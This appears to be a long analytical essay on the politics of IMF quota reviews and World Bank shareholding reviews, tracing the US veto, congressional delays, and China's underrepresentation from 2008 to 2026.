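The basic method in 2008 was to close the same proportion of the gap between actual and calculated quota share for every underrepresented member. The members then negotiated several exceptions. Emerging economies whose share of world GDP at purchasing power parity was more than 75 percent larger than their quota share got an increase of at least 40 percent over their quota before 2006. This took India's quota share to 2.44 percent, above its calculated share of 2.00 percent. The four countries that had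 already gained in 2006 got at least another 15 percent. The two rounds together still closed only about 30 percent of the gap for China, whose calculated share was 6.39 percent at the time.

Six richer countries, including the United States, gave up part of the quota increase they could have claimed. The United States took only enough to keep its voting share at its 2006 level of 16.73 percent. This required its quota share to rise from 17.08 to 17.67 percent, because the tripling of basic votes diluted the voting share of every large member.

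The IMF (2008) stressed that 135 of its 185 members would gain voting share under the package. Most gained very little, and many only through the basic votes. Emerging and developing countries as a group gained 2.7 percentage points of the votes but only 1.1 points of the quotas. Brookings' *Reform of IMF Quota Shares and Voting Shares*, written before the governors voted, called the improvements modest and far short of what the IMF needed.

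The 2008 quota increases could not take effect until the amendment on basic votes took effect in March 2011. By the time China got its increase from the 2008 package, the governors had already approved the next package.

### The 2010 package

In 2010 the United States used its veto to push for reform. The Articles provided for an Executive Board of 20 directors, but the Board had 24, and the governments of richer European countries helped fill ten of those seats. Keeping the four additional seats required American agreement, so the United States could use its veto to dissolve them. Inter Press Service's *IMF Criticised for 'Fancy Footwork' over Real Reforms* (2010) reports that it used this power in August to make the Europeans more open to change.

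The Executive Board proposed the package in November 2010. It would double total quotas from SDR 238.4 billion to SDR 476.8 billion and realign the shares. The advanced European countries promised to give up two of their seats on the Board. An amendment to the Articles would make all directors elected, ending the right of the five largest members to appoint their own. This would make little practical difference to the United States, which has enough votes to elect a director by itself.

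According to the IMF (2010), governors with 95.32 percent of all votes, including the US governor, had voted in favour when voting closed on 15 December 2010.

China gained the most, rising from sixth place to third as its quota share went from 4.00 to 6.39 percent. The United States' quota share fell from about 17.7 to 17.4 percent and its voting share from 16.7 to 16.5, so it kept its veto.

The IMF advertised a shift of more than six percentage points of quota share to "dynamic" emerging and developing countries. In the table published with the proposal (IMF 2010), that shift is 6.0 points, but emerging and developing countries as a whole gain only 2.8. More than half of the dynamic economies' gain therefore came from other emerging and developing countries, such as Saudi Arabia, which lost 0.8 points. The other 2.8 points came from advanced economies, which still had 57.7 percent of the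 quotas.

### Five years of waiting

The governors' resolution made the quota increases conditional on two further approvals. Members with 70 percent of the quotas had to consent to the increases, which was possible without the United States. The amendment on the Executive Board also had to enter into force, and its 85 percent threshold could not be met without American acceptance. The amendment mattered little to the United States in practice, but by withholding approval of it, Congress could hold up the doubling of quotas and the shift towards China.

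The members had aimed to finish by October 2012. In March 2012, according to the IMF (2012), only 66 members with 45.36 percent of the votes had accepted the amendment. In June the total was about two thirds of the threshold, or roughly 57 percent, so approval by Congress would not have been enough. By January 2014, 141 members with 76.1 percent had accepted, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 14/22*. The American votes would have brought the total to almost 93 percent, so for the last two years the outcome depended on the United States alone.

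The administration was slow too. For several years it tried to get Congress to introduce the legislation without a formal budget request, and it began including one only in its 2014 budget. In the spring of 2014 the Senate added the IMF measures to a bill on aid for Ukraine, but the bill passed without them.

Congress was asked to move about $57 billion to the American quota from the credit line the United States had promised the IMF under the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), without increasing the total US commitment. Through the NAB, 38 members can lend to the IMF when its own resources run short. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015), the transfer would raise the quota from $58.5 billion to $115.2 billion and cut the credit line from $95.9 billion to $39.1 billion.

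The United States has more control over the money it commits to the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) than over its quota. The IMF can use the NAB credit lines only after participants with 85 percent of the commitments agree to activate them, which gives the United States a veto. A simple majority of the Executive Board can lend quota money. Opponents of the reform therefore had a fairly good point when they said that the stricter procedure protected taxpayers, even though the United States had never lost money on its quota. Supporters answered that the same procedure made the IMF slower in a crisis.

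Opponents also argued that the IMF already had enough money and that Europe, then in the eurozone crisis, could afford to rescue itself. Some doubted that emerging economies shared the norms of the existing institutions and expected that giving them more votes would move IMF policy away from American preferences. The reform also posed a budgetary problem. In 2009 Congress had needed to set aside $5 billion to cover the risk on about $108 billion of new commitments, so even a transfer between two accounts might require new spending authority.

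Congress finally approved the reforms on 18 December 2015 as part of a large spending bill. China's central bank welcomed the approval "after protracted delay", as *China Welcomes U.S. Ratification of Imf Quota Reforms* reports. In return, the bill as the Congressional Research Service described it the day before contained several conditions:

- The Treasury had to certify that it had taken all necessary steps to seek an end to the "systemic exemption". The IMF had introduced this rule in 2010 so that it could lend to Greece. It allowed very large loans to a country with doubtful debts if a refusal might endanger other economies.
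- The American director had to consult Congress before approving large IMF loans, and the Treasury had to send it an analysis of the borrower's debt.
- American participation in the NAB would end in December 2022 unless Congress renewed it.
- The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had to write further reports, including an annual one on the IMF's activities.

IMF staff already supported abolishing the systemic exemption, which Congress was pressing for. The amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016). By then, members with close to 98 percent of the quotas had consented to their increases, and they had 30 days to pay.

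### Attempts to go around Congress

In January 2015 the Executive Board proposed a resolution expressing "deep regret" at the delay and asked for interim steps by the end of June. The IMF's *Press Release No. 15/20* (2015) states that these steps would not replace the 2010 reforms. Christine Lagarde, the IMF's managing director, had asked her staff for options that did not need action by the US Congress.

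One option was to give a few underrepresented countries another ad hoc increase, as in 2006. The Congressional Research Service reported that most experts expected this outcome. It required the US administration's vote but no US legislation, provided that the American quota stayed unchanged.

The other option was to separate the quota increases from the amendment. Paulo Nogueira Batista, then an executive director of the IMF, and Torres, a former one, argued for this in *How to reform the IMF now*. They thought the link had never been necessary, since the two measures had different purposes and approval procedures. The governors could remove the link by another 85 percent vote. Members that had consented to their new quotas could then pay for them, and the United States would follow when Congress was ready.

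If every other member had taken up its new quota while the United States kept its old one, the American share would have fallen to about 9 percent of the votes, too few for a veto. Nogueira Batista and Torres suggested a political guarantee that the governors would not consider any decision requiring 85 percent of the votes without American consent until the United States had raised its quota. They expected Congress to act faster if doing so would restore the veto.

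The proposal was clever, but it ran into the commitment problem. The United States would have traded a veto written into the Articles for a promise from members with over 90 percent of the votes, who could have broken it. The danger was probably small, because Congress could have restored the American share at any time by approving the new quota. Still, the administration itself would have had to vote for the change and then defend it before a hostile Congress. The Congressional Research Service thought it extremely unlikely that any administration would agree.

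### A veto in the hands of a legislature

The 2010 package reduced the United States' voting share by about 0.2 percentage points and left its veto intact, and the US administration had helped to bring the package about. A declining power clinging to its votes is therefore a poor description of the United States in these years. Some opponents worried about giving emerging economies more influence, but the conditions in the final bill concerned lending policy, money and the oversight of American officials, and did not change any country's quota.

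This is roughly what one would expect from a legislature that votes only after a deal has been negotiated. The other members had bargained with the administration and made concessions to it, but their agreement did not bind Congress. Congress could hardly rewrite the quota shares, since any change would have reopened a deal among 187 countries, but it could make its approval depend on things it wanted from its own government. Ranck and Smith's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* describes the delay as a five-year struggle between the executive and legislative branches. The other members had no part in this dispute but had to wait for its outcome.

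Congress also had little to lose by waiting. As long as it did nothing, the United States kept its old share and its veto, though the delay caused some irritation abroad. Without the link to the amendment, each month of delay would have threatened to dilute the American share, and Congress would have had a strong reason to hurry. But then the administration might well have refused to vote for the package in December 2010, because it could not be sure of getting a law through Congress in time.

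The delay mainly hurt the IMF and the members waiting for larger shares. The IMF had to rely on temporary loans from its members in place of permanent quotas. Because the reform was blocked, it also put off the next general review, which the governors had wanted by January 2014. Meanwhile, the world economy kept changing. The 6.39 percent of quotas that China received in 2016 matched its calculated share on 2005 data. On 2013 data, its calculated share was already 11.3 percent.

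## Why China's IMF share has not changed since 2016

China has 6.40 percent of IMF quotas, almost exactly the share it received in early 2016. Members have completed two general quota reviews since then. The fifteenth ended in 2020 without an increase. In the sixteenth, completed in December 2023, members approved a 50 percent increase for every country, which would leave relative shares unchanged. That increase had still not taken effect by mid-October 2026, because it requires U.S. consent and Congress had not approved it.

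### Two reviews without a realignment

During Donald Trump's first term, Mark Sobel proposed a way to give China a larger share in *Ceding Influence in the IMF and Hurting U.S. Interests*. Sobel had handled IMF policy at the US Treasury and later represented the United States at the IMF. He wanted a modest quota increase that would put China clearly in second place and keep the American voting share constant. In return, China would disclose its overseas lending and agree to write down debts that its borrowers could not repay. *The United States and IMF Resources*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, contains a similar plan. Such an increase would have needed a US law, because the American quota would have had to grow as well.

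The fifteenth review closed without a deal of this kind. The sixteenth produced more money but no realignment of shares. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), a Boston University report, calls this outcome unprecedented in recent history. An equal increase was probably the easiest to agree on, since it dilutes no member's share. Members coupled it with a reduction, or "rollback", of their credit lines under the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), so it also lets the IMF rely less on borrowed money.

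The members put off a realignment of quota shares and asked the Executive Board to develop options for one by June 2025, including a new quota formula. In April 2026 they still had no new formula and had agreed only to work on one.

### Why the increase waits for the United States

According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), no member's quota rises until members that together hold 85 percent of all quotas accept their own increases and lenders that together provide 90 percent of NAB credit accept the rollback.

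The United States has 17.42 percent of quotas, so the other 190 members cannot reach 85 percent without it. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented, among them China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. American consent would have brought the total to about 90 percent. Italy, Mexico and Argentina had not consented either, but the increase could go ahead without them. Of the 40 NAB lenders, 38 had agreed, with 83.9 percent of the credit. The United States was one of the two that had not, and its credit line is large enough to decide that vote too.

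The 85 percent threshold lets Congress delay as long as it likes without reducing the American voting share. For the 2010 increases, the corresponding threshold was 70 percent, and Congress could hold them up only because they were linked to an amendment. If the threshold had again been 70 percent, with no other condition, the 132 members could have taken up their new quotas in October 2025, and the American voting share would have fallen to about 12 percent, too little for a veto.

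The original deadline for consent was November 2024. The Executive Board has extended it four times, by six months each, to May 2025, November 2025, May 2026 and 15 November 2026. It approved the last extension on 8 May 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). An extension takes only a majority of the votes cast, so the Board can easily keep the offer open.

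The delay has done the IMF little immediate harm. The IMF also borrows from individual members under bilateral agreements, and by October 2025 creditors providing 86 percent of the committed money had extended their agreements. Six creditors had not yet ratified their extensions, which temporarily cut the IMF's lending capacity by about 2 percent.

The Trump administration has asked Congress for the quota increase twice. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury International Programs*, the request for fiscal 2026, put the budget cost at zero because the larger quota comes with a smaller NAB commitment. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters that the spending bill passed in early March 2026 left the increase out. The administration repeated the request in its 2027 budget. In April, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, was optimistic that Congress would approve it that year, according to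 Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026).

Some members of Congress want conditions concerning China. A proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June, would authorise the increase together with the NAB rollback. It would also require the United States to oppose a larger weight for China's currency in the basket that determines the SDR's value, unless the Treasury first reported on China's conduct. The *China Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026*, a bill that reached the full House the same month, would require the United States to vote against quota increases for countries with certain exchange-rate practices.

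On 14 October 2026, a month before the deadline, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration was still working to secure congressional approval.

### Whether the increase would help China

China's share would stay the same under the sixteenth review, yet much of the American opposition to the review is about China. Lawder and Shalal report that some Republicans object to the pledge that accompanied it in 2023, in which members promised to develop a new formula for later changes. According to a separate report by Lawder, that formula should give more votes to large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. The pledge commits the United States to very little, since the country could still veto any later realignment.

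Another objection concerns China's loans to poor countries, some of which can no longer repay them. The Blind Spot's *It's ransomware, Scott, but not as we know it* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that China is keen on the increase because more permanent IMF money would help it manage these bad loans. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity, an American advocacy group, makes the same complaint in *Why Is Trump Funding the Globalist IMF?*, accusing the IMF of repeatedly bailing out Chinese lending. A country in trouble can use IMF money to keep paying its other creditors, and Bessent has also complained about IMF resources being used to repay official creditors in full. But this is a problem with the IMF's lending terms. The Treasury expects the NAB rollback to offset the new quota money, so the IMF would have no more to lend in total than it does now.

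The opponents' argument about control is better. The blog post *Mistake* (2026) points out that the United States would lose its veto over the use of any money that moves from the NAB into quotas. Congress had already heard this argument before it approved the 2010 reforms.

Around April 2026, Sobel answered a Wall Street Journal editorial against the deal, and Traders Union's *Quota agreement limits China to 6 percent IMF share despite stronger GDP* summarises his reply. He noted that China produces over 16 percent of world GDP and that the deal would keep its IMF share at 6 percent, so passing the legislation would not help China. He added that the IMF had not activated the NAB or its bilateral dollar funding for about a decade. The opponents therefore want to keep a veto over money the IMF has not needed in that time, though the veto could matter a great deal in the next big crisis.

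Sobel is clearly right about voting power. China's quota would grow by about SDR 15.2 billion, and its bilateral loan commitment of SDR 15.6 billion would end once the increases took effect. China would replace a temporary commitment with a permanent one of about the same size and keep the same voting share. It may still gain indirectly if its debtors get help sooner, but so would every other creditor.

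### What the current formula would do

Colodenco and colleagues calculated what would happen if the IMF redistributed all its quotas strictly according to the 2008 formula. The American voting share would fall to 13.99 percent, too little for a veto. China's would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent, also too little for a veto.

The starting point matches the IMF's own data, in which China has 6.40 percent of quotas and, with its basic votes included, 6.08 percent of the votes. The results imply that the formula assigns about 14.8 percent of quotas to the United States and 14.6 percent to China. Using data up to 2013, the IMF calculated these shares at 14.5 and 11.3 percent. China's calculated share has kept rising in the decade or so since, while the American one has hardly changed.

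The simulation redistributes all quotas, which is unrealistic. Colodenco and colleagues acknowledge that the IMF normally applies the formula only to newly created quotas and leaves the old ones in place. It has little choice, since few members would consent to a cut. The effect on the American veto therefore depends on how large the next increase is and who receives it.

The following table keeps the calculated shares at 14.8 and 14.6 percent and varies the method. The first row uses the votes of April 2025, and the second uses the Boston University results. The other rows are calculated from the same figures and the IMF's rule for converting quotas into votes.

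| Method | American voting share | China's voting share |
|---|---|---|
| No realignment, with or without the sixteenth review | 16.49% | 6.08% |
| All quotas redistributed by the formula | 13.99% | 13.84% |
| Quotas rise by 50 percent, and the formula distributes all of the increase | 15.66% | 8.66% |
| Quotas rise by 100 percent, and the formula distributes all of the increase | 15.24% | 9.96% |
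| Only China's quota rises, until China reaches its calculated share | 15.05% | 13.84% |

If the formula applied only to new quotas, total quotas would have to grow by almost 150 percent before the United States lost its veto. A 50 percent increase, like the one in 2023, would raise China's voting share by more than two fifths and leave the United States well above 15 percent.

The last row shows that China could reach its full calculated share through a single ad hoc increase and the United States would still have its veto, though by a very small margin. Like the 2006 increases, this would not require an act of Congress.

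The American veto lets the United States stop a realignment, but the wish to preserve that veto only partly explains why it would. Colodenco and colleagues quote Paulo Nogueira Batista's remark that "veto power is used to protect veto power", which is clearly true in part. An American government with 15.05 percent of the votes would have no room for another concession, but the United States could concede a good deal to China before its share came close to that level. Rivalry with China and other countries' reluctance to lose votes must account for much of the delay.

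### What the members want

Almost everyone at the IMF agrees that quotas should reflect members' positions in the world economy. In October 2025 the chair of the International Monetary and Financial Committee, which advises the Board of Governors, repeated this aim and added that a realignment should protect the poorest members' shares (Bretton Woods Project, 2025). But IMF members disagree about how to measure a country's position and who should give up votes.

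The United States wants a new formula before any realignment. In April, Bessent told the committee that IMF shares should reflect members' relative positions and that a case for future quota reviews must rest on the IMF's need for resources (*Statement by Mr. Bessent*, 2026). He repeated both points in October and said that the IMF "has sufficient resources to accomplish its mission" (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*, 2026).

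Together, these conditions would be hard to meet. If the IMF has enough money, there is no case for another general increase. Without new quotas, China's share can grow only if other members accept cuts. An ad hoc increase for China would avoid those cuts, but Bessent's demand for a new formula means it could not be based on the 2008 formula. He did not say in April what the new formula should contain.

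The United States has good reason to dislike the existing quota formula and would do much better if GDP at market exchange rates counted for more. *Прагът от 15 процента*, an article on the Bulgarian opinion site Pogled.info, puts the American share of world GDP at purchasing power parity in 2025 at 14.83 percent and China's at 19.61 percent. Quotas in those proportions would give China a veto and take away the American one. The dispute over how to measure "relative position in the world economy" is therefore also about which of the two countries could block decisions.

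The Trump administration also has reason to value its current position in the IMF. It has left dozens of international bodies, but GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* explains that weighted voting and the American veto make the IMF a useful instrument of American influence, particularly in a financial crisis.

China accepted its part of the equal increase, although it gains no voting share from it. It wants the realignment to follow soon, and at the annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026 its central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, called for firm deadlines and an immediate review of the formula, according to Pogled.info. American and other Western officials have held back changes that would give China more votes at the IMF and the World Bank. The Business Times' *China’s funding of development institutions up sharply* reports that they argue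 there is no consensus on a realignment and that China is not transparent enough. The first argument is rather circular, since the governments that cite the lack of consensus are among those withholding their agreement. The second is more substantial, and Sobel's earlier plan shows that votes can be offered in exchange for transparency.

The G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates its positions on the IMF, said in 2024 that the underrepresentation of emerging and developing economies undermines the IMF's "legitimacy and credibility". These economies produce about 60 percent of world GDP at purchasing power parity and have 40 percent of the votes, according to the Boston University figures.

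Developing countries do not all want the same remedy. If the IMF applied the current formula in full, China would gain voting power partly at the expense of sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Central Asia, because their economies have grown more slowly. More basic votes would help most developing countries but reduce China's share of the vote. A poor African country may therefore support China's general complaint but have good reason to oppose applying the formula in full.

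Chatham House's *The IMF must keep pace with a changing world economy* (2025) describes an adjustment that would require the United States and some other advanced economies to share power. China needs another 8.2 percentage points of quota share to reach its calculated share, but the United States can give up less than 1.6 points without losing its veto. If it keeps the veto, at least 6.6 points would have to come from other members, and protecting the poorest members' shares would leave Europe and Japan to supply much of that.

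European governments will probably defend the openness variable in the formula. Colodenco and colleagues argue that it counts cross-border flows twice and so favours advanced economies. They would prefer to drop it but think this is very unlikely to win enough support. Japan's share of the votes, 6.14 percent, is well above its share of world GDP, which is about 3.5 percent at purchasing power parity.

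Japan can point to its lending, though, as the IMF's figures for October 2025 make clear.

| Member | Share of quotas | Share of NAB credit | Share of bilateral loan commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6.47% | 18.39% | 13.29% |
| China | 6.40% | 8.70% | 10.91% |
| Germany | 5.59% | 7.07% | 10.70% |
| France | 4.23% | 5.20% | 8.09% |

Only quotas bring votes. China could use these figures to argue that it supports the IMF more than its voting share suggests, but Japan could make the same argument with even better figures. If voluntary lending counted towards quotas, Japan would have a reasonable argument against losing votes to China.

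Colodenco and colleagues looked for a formula that members might still accept. They assumed that neither the United States nor the euro area and the United Kingdom together would accept losing the ability to block, and that these incumbents would not let China gain a veto. One proposal gives GDP 85 percent of the weight, keeps variability, and drops openness and reserves. The other keeps openness at 15 percent and drops variability and reserves. Both also compress large shares more by lowering the exponent from 0.95 to about 0.90. In effect, Colodenco and colleagues chose the formula to fit an acceptable distribution of power. The 2008 formula was also a political compromise, and members able to block a new one are unlikely to judge it without first working out their own shares.

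### The Diriyah principles

In April 2026, the IMF published the eight Diriyah Guiding Principles, the members' latest attempt to make progress. The principles are named after an April 2025 declaration, in which the members decided to agree on general principles before negotiating shares. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), the committee's chair endorsed the Diriyah principles as a guide for the seventeenth review. That review is due by December 2028 under the five-year rule.

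The fifth principle matters most for China. Under it, changes in quota shares should reduce "representation gaps" and better reflect members' positions in the world economy, while protecting the poorest members and avoiding "excessive change" in any one member's share in a single review. Because this last condition covers increases as well as decreases, it protects a European state from a sudden loss and also limits how quickly China can gain, even if other members were willing to give up the votes.

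The members did not define "excessive". Under the same principle, a formula should guide the changes "in conjunction with other considerations deemed relevant by the membership", which also leaves plenty of room for negotiation. Japan could cite its lending as one such consideration, and the United States could cite China's lack of transparency. According to the preamble, the members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets the standards they set for it.

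In October, Bessent cited the Diriyah principles to support his view that future reviews should rest on the need for resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). His reading is selective, because under the fifth principle a review is an opportunity to examine both the IMF's resources and the distribution of quota shares. A member that wants a realignment could also cite that principle, even if the IMF had all the money it needed.

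Other principles are also less neutral than they look. The fourth is that quota discussions should remain "firmly anchored in IMF governing bodies", whereas Colodenco and colleagues had advised developing countries to build pressure through the United Nations and the G20, where the IMF's voting shares do not apply. The sixth takes the 2025 Executive Board as the baseline for any change in seats, which gives present holders an argument for keeping theirs. The eighth is that all members should carry out completed reforms promptly. The United States was then holding up the sixteenth review, but the principle contains no deadline or penalty that would make Congress act.

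China's biggest gain so far, in the 2010 package, was 2.4 percentage points of quota share. If members treated that as the limit for one review, China would need four reviews to close its gap of 8.2 points. Even if all four produced realignments that took effect on schedule, fifteen years would pass between the first and the last, and China's calculated share might have changed again by then.

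## The World Bank's shareholding reviews

The United States can block any change in voting shares by itself at the IMF, but not at the World Bank, where members can issue new shares with 75 percent of the votes. Even so, China has gained no more voting power at the Bank than at the IMF. Its voting share at the Bank rose from 2.78 percent before 2008 to 5.71 percent under a 2018 agreement, and two reviews since then have ended without a change.

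### How members gain votes

An IBRD member has one vote per share plus an equal part of the basic votes. With 189 members, this works out as

voting share = 0.9445 × share of capital + (5.55 percent ÷ 189)

Once every member has taken up its shares from the 2018 agreement, the United States will have 16.77 percent of the capital and 15.87 percent of the votes. Its voting share will be less than one percentage point above what it needs to block a decision that requires an 85 percent majority, compared with one and a half points at the IMF.

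Under the World Bank's *Articles of Agreement*, members can transfer their shares only to the Bank, not to each other. To increase its holding, a member therefore needs either new shares or shares that the Bank has authorised but not yet allocated.

| Decision | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Loans and most other business | Majority of the votes cast |
| Allocating shares that already exist | Simple majority of voting power |
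| Issuing new shares | 75 percent of all votes |
| Amending the Articles, for example to raise basic votes | 85 percent of all votes and three fifths of the members |
| Amending the right to buy new shares, the right to leave, or the limit on members' liability | Acceptance by every member |

The United States has often lost votes on loans. The Heritage Foundation's *World Bank Snookers U.S. Congress Again*, a complaint from a conservative American think tank, counts 73 World Bank Group loans that the Bank approved in fiscal years 1983 to 1987 even though the United States voted no or abstained.

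To block new shares, opponents need more than 25 percent of the votes. The United States and Japan together have 22.70 percent, so they need another sizeable member, such as Italy, to join them. As at the IMF, not voting has the same effect as voting against a proposal. In 1979 a World Bank official reviewed the votes expected on one decision and concluded that the Bank would not have the required 75 percent in time for a meeting in Belgrade, although the official was sure of the British vote by the end of December.

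### The right to buy new shares

When the Bank increases its authorised capital, the Articles entitle each member to a "reasonable opportunity" to buy new shares in proportion to its existing holding, though no member has to buy any. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, argue that this right lets any shareholder veto its own dilution, and that the Bank's constitution therefore contradicts the principle that votes should follow economic weight.

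In the four-member body from the first section, A has 40 shares, B 30, C 20 and D 10. Suppose the body wants to issue 40 new shares to D. If the others claim none of them, D ends up with 50 out of 140, or 36 percent. But C can claim a fifth of the new shares, which is eight. If only C does so, it has 28 out of 140 and keeps its 20 percent, while D still rises to 30 percent and the percentages of A and B fall. D stays at 10 percent only if A, B and C all claim their portions.

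C can thus protect its own share but cannot stop the issue or D's rise. It also has to pay for its eight shares, whereas a veto costs nothing to use. The right is therefore worth least to poor countries, some of which struggle to pay even for shares the Bank has set aside for them. As worded, the right also doesn't apply to an increase in basic votes or to shares left over from an earlier increase.

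Vestergaard and Wade are therefore right that a member with money can avoid being diluted when new shares are issued, but "veto" is too strong a word. The right does give members a good bargaining position. The World Bank's *Dynamic Formula* (2016), a report by its executive directors, acknowledges that all countries have the right not to be diluted by new capital, and concludes that a realignment has to avoid excessive losses for any of them. In 2018, according to Vestergaard and Wade, 92 countries accepted a smaller voting share, and the agreement ensured that none lost more than 5 percent of its previous share.

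### From 80 to 85 percent

The IBRD's original Articles required three fifths of the members and four fifths of the votes for an amendment. If that rule had stayed in place, the United States would have had no veto by 2008, when it held 16.34 percent of the votes.

The change to 85 percent probably came with an amendment that the Bank sent to the United States on 27 February 1987. Congress authorised the American governor to accept it that December, according to the U.S. Code's *Additional amendments to Articles of Agreement* (2021). The law does not describe the amendment, but a similar law for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the Bank's sister body for private investment, does give details. The U.S. Code's *Authority to agree to amendments to Articles of Agreement* authorises raising the vote required to amend the IFC's Articles from four fifths to 85 percent, and the vote required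 to increase its capital from three quarters to four fifths.

Lipscy found that Japan was gaining influence at the Bank in these years. Gianaris (1990), in *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank*, noted that Japan had recently reached second place at the IMF too. The United States could have kept its share by buying its full proportion of each capital increase, but that would have cost money and left less room for Japan. With a higher majority required for amendments, it could let its share fall below 20 percent and still block them.

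This motive is likely, but it is inferred from the numbers and dates. It is simpler than what happened at the IMF, where the Europeans first demanded the 85 percent threshold for their own benefit. The United States could not pass the amendment alone, so other members also had to agree, and they may have seen the higher threshold as a fair exchange for a smaller American share.

### The Dynamic Formula

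For much of its history, the Bank based its discussions of shares on the IMF's quota reviews. It stopped doing so in 2010, and in 2016 its members agreed on a formula of their own:

calculated share = (0.80*E* + 0.20*D*)^0.95

- *E* is economic weight, a country's share of world GDP averaged over five years, with the same 60/40 blend of market exchange rates and purchasing power parity as in the IMF formula.
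- *D* is the country's share of contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for poor countries. Donors refill it every few years. The last three rounds count for 80 percent and all earlier ones for 20 percent, with a bonus for first-time donors so that their lack of past contributions doesn't count against them.

The exponent compresses large shares, as at the IMF. Before compression, a country gains one percentage point of calculated share for every five additional percentage points of IDA's funding it provides.

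Developing countries objected that the IDA variable counted gifts to IDA as a contribution to the Bank's work but not the interest they had paid on the Bank's loans. Counting interest would have raised the shares of large borrowers. Vestergaard and Wade report that most shareholders would not accept this, while the World Bank says only that the directors dropped the idea because of technical issues and differing views. Both payments support the Bank, but a borrower gets a loan in return for its interest, while a donor to IDA gets no money back. That is a reasonable argument for treating the payments differently, though it also favours the countries that already had the most votes.

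In 2020 China held 6.011 percent of the capital, assuming full take-up of the 2018 shares, and had a calculated share of 12.047 percent. The gap of about 6.04 points was 100.4 percent of China's actual share, so that share would have had to double to match the calculated one. The World Bank's *2020 Shareholding Review* (2021) describes this measure of misalignment as a percentage of the calculated share, but its figures use the actual share. As a percentage of its calculated share, China's shortfall was 50 percent.

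The first two columns of the next table come from the World Bank's *2020 Shareholding Review* (2020) and are converted into votes using the rule above.

| Member | Share of capital | Calculated share | Voting share | Voting share if the formula set all shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.77% | 18.25% | 15.87% | 17.27% |
| Japan | 7.20% | 6.93% | 6.83% | 6.58% |
| China | 6.01% | 12.05% | 5.71% | 11.41% |
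| United Kingdom | 3.91% | 5.65% | 3.73% | 5.36% |
| France | 3.91% | 3.74% | 3.73% | 3.57% |
| India | 3.07% | 3.73% | 2.93% | 3.55% |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.77% | 1.12% | 2.65% | 1.09% |

The United States would lose its veto if the IMF applied its formula in full, but on these figures the Bank's formula would have made that veto safer. The Bank's formula gives more weight to GDP and leaves out trade openness and reserves, where the American share is small. The United Kingdom would also have gained a lot. Its economy is about as large as France's, so most of the difference between their calculated shares must come from their IDA contributions.

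The United States would do worse if the Bank issued new shares to China alone. China would need about 190,000 new shares to reach its calculated share, in addition to the Bank's existing 2.78 million or so. The American voting share would then fall to 14.85 percent, too little to block amendments. The United States could not stop such an issue by itself, so its veto over amendments would depend on its right to buy new shares in proportion to its holding. Buying about 32,000 would keep its voting share unchanged.

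### China's gains in 2010 and 2018

Vestergaard and Wade, who interviewed more than a dozen directors and staff, compiled the voting shares agreed in each round.

| Stage | China | United States | Japan | Developing and transition countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 2.78% | 16.34% | 7.84% | 42.60% |
| After the 2010 agreement | 4.45% | 15.98% | 6.89% | 47.19% |
| After the 2018 agreement | 5.71% | 15.87% | 6.83% | 47.40% |

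The first round, carried out in two stages in 2008 and 2010, moved 4.59 percentage points of voting power to developing and transition countries, a group that still includes rich members such as Korea and Singapore. It also raised basic votes, which had fallen to 2.8 percent of the total. China overtook Germany, France and the United Kingdom to become the third-largest shareholder.

Members had no agreed formula for the allocation. They built it up from various thresholds and ratios, and many people told Vestergaard and Wade that ad hoc backroom deals had really decided it. The World Bank lists six countries, including China and the United States, that agreed in 2010 not to buy all the shares they were eligible for. The governors decided to review shareholdings every five years, but agreed that the 2010 method would not be the starting point for the next review.

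That review began in 2015, when the governors adopted a set of principles at their meeting in Lima. The guiding principle is an "equitable balance of voting power", which members can assess country by country or between groups of countries. Comparing individual countries favours large underrepresented ones such as China, while comparing groups implies that developing countries together should move towards half of the votes. Rich countries prefer the group comparison, according to Vestergaard and Wade. One director from a rich country asked them, "Since when do the customers control a bank?"

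The review ended in 2018 with a capital increase of over 20 percent. Part of the increase was selective, to realign shareholdings, and the rest was general, raising each member's holding by the same proportion. China received 46,405 shares from the selective part and 13,860 from the general part, and its voting share grew by 1.26 percentage points. The next-largest gain, Qatar's, was 0.037 points. Developing and transition countries as a group gained only half a point, because much of China's gain came from others in the group. Saudi Arabia lost the most, 0.139 points, followed by the United States with 0.109.

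More than half of that half-point only made up for earlier losses. Some developing countries had not bought the shares available to them under the 2010 agreement, often because their parliaments did not approve the money. These countries had little reason to hurry because, unlike a larger IMF quota, a larger shareholding in the Bank does not let a country borrow more.

China remained behind Japan. One person told Vestergaard and Wade that Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea" than let China pass it. They add that the United States also prefers Japan in second place, because Japan usually supports it. China's calculated share in 2020 was so far above Japan's that closing even a third of the gap between China's actual and calculated shares would have moved it ahead of Japan.

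### Two reviews without new shares

The next review began in 2020. The 2018 agreement had moved 32 of the 44 previously underrepresented countries closer to their calculated shares. According to the World Bank, 30 of those 32 had slipped back by 2020, and 28 were further behind than before the agreement. Their economies had grown, and the formula used newer data. Under the formula, 43 countries with 46.7 percent of the capital were now underrepresented, and the other 146 were overrepresented.

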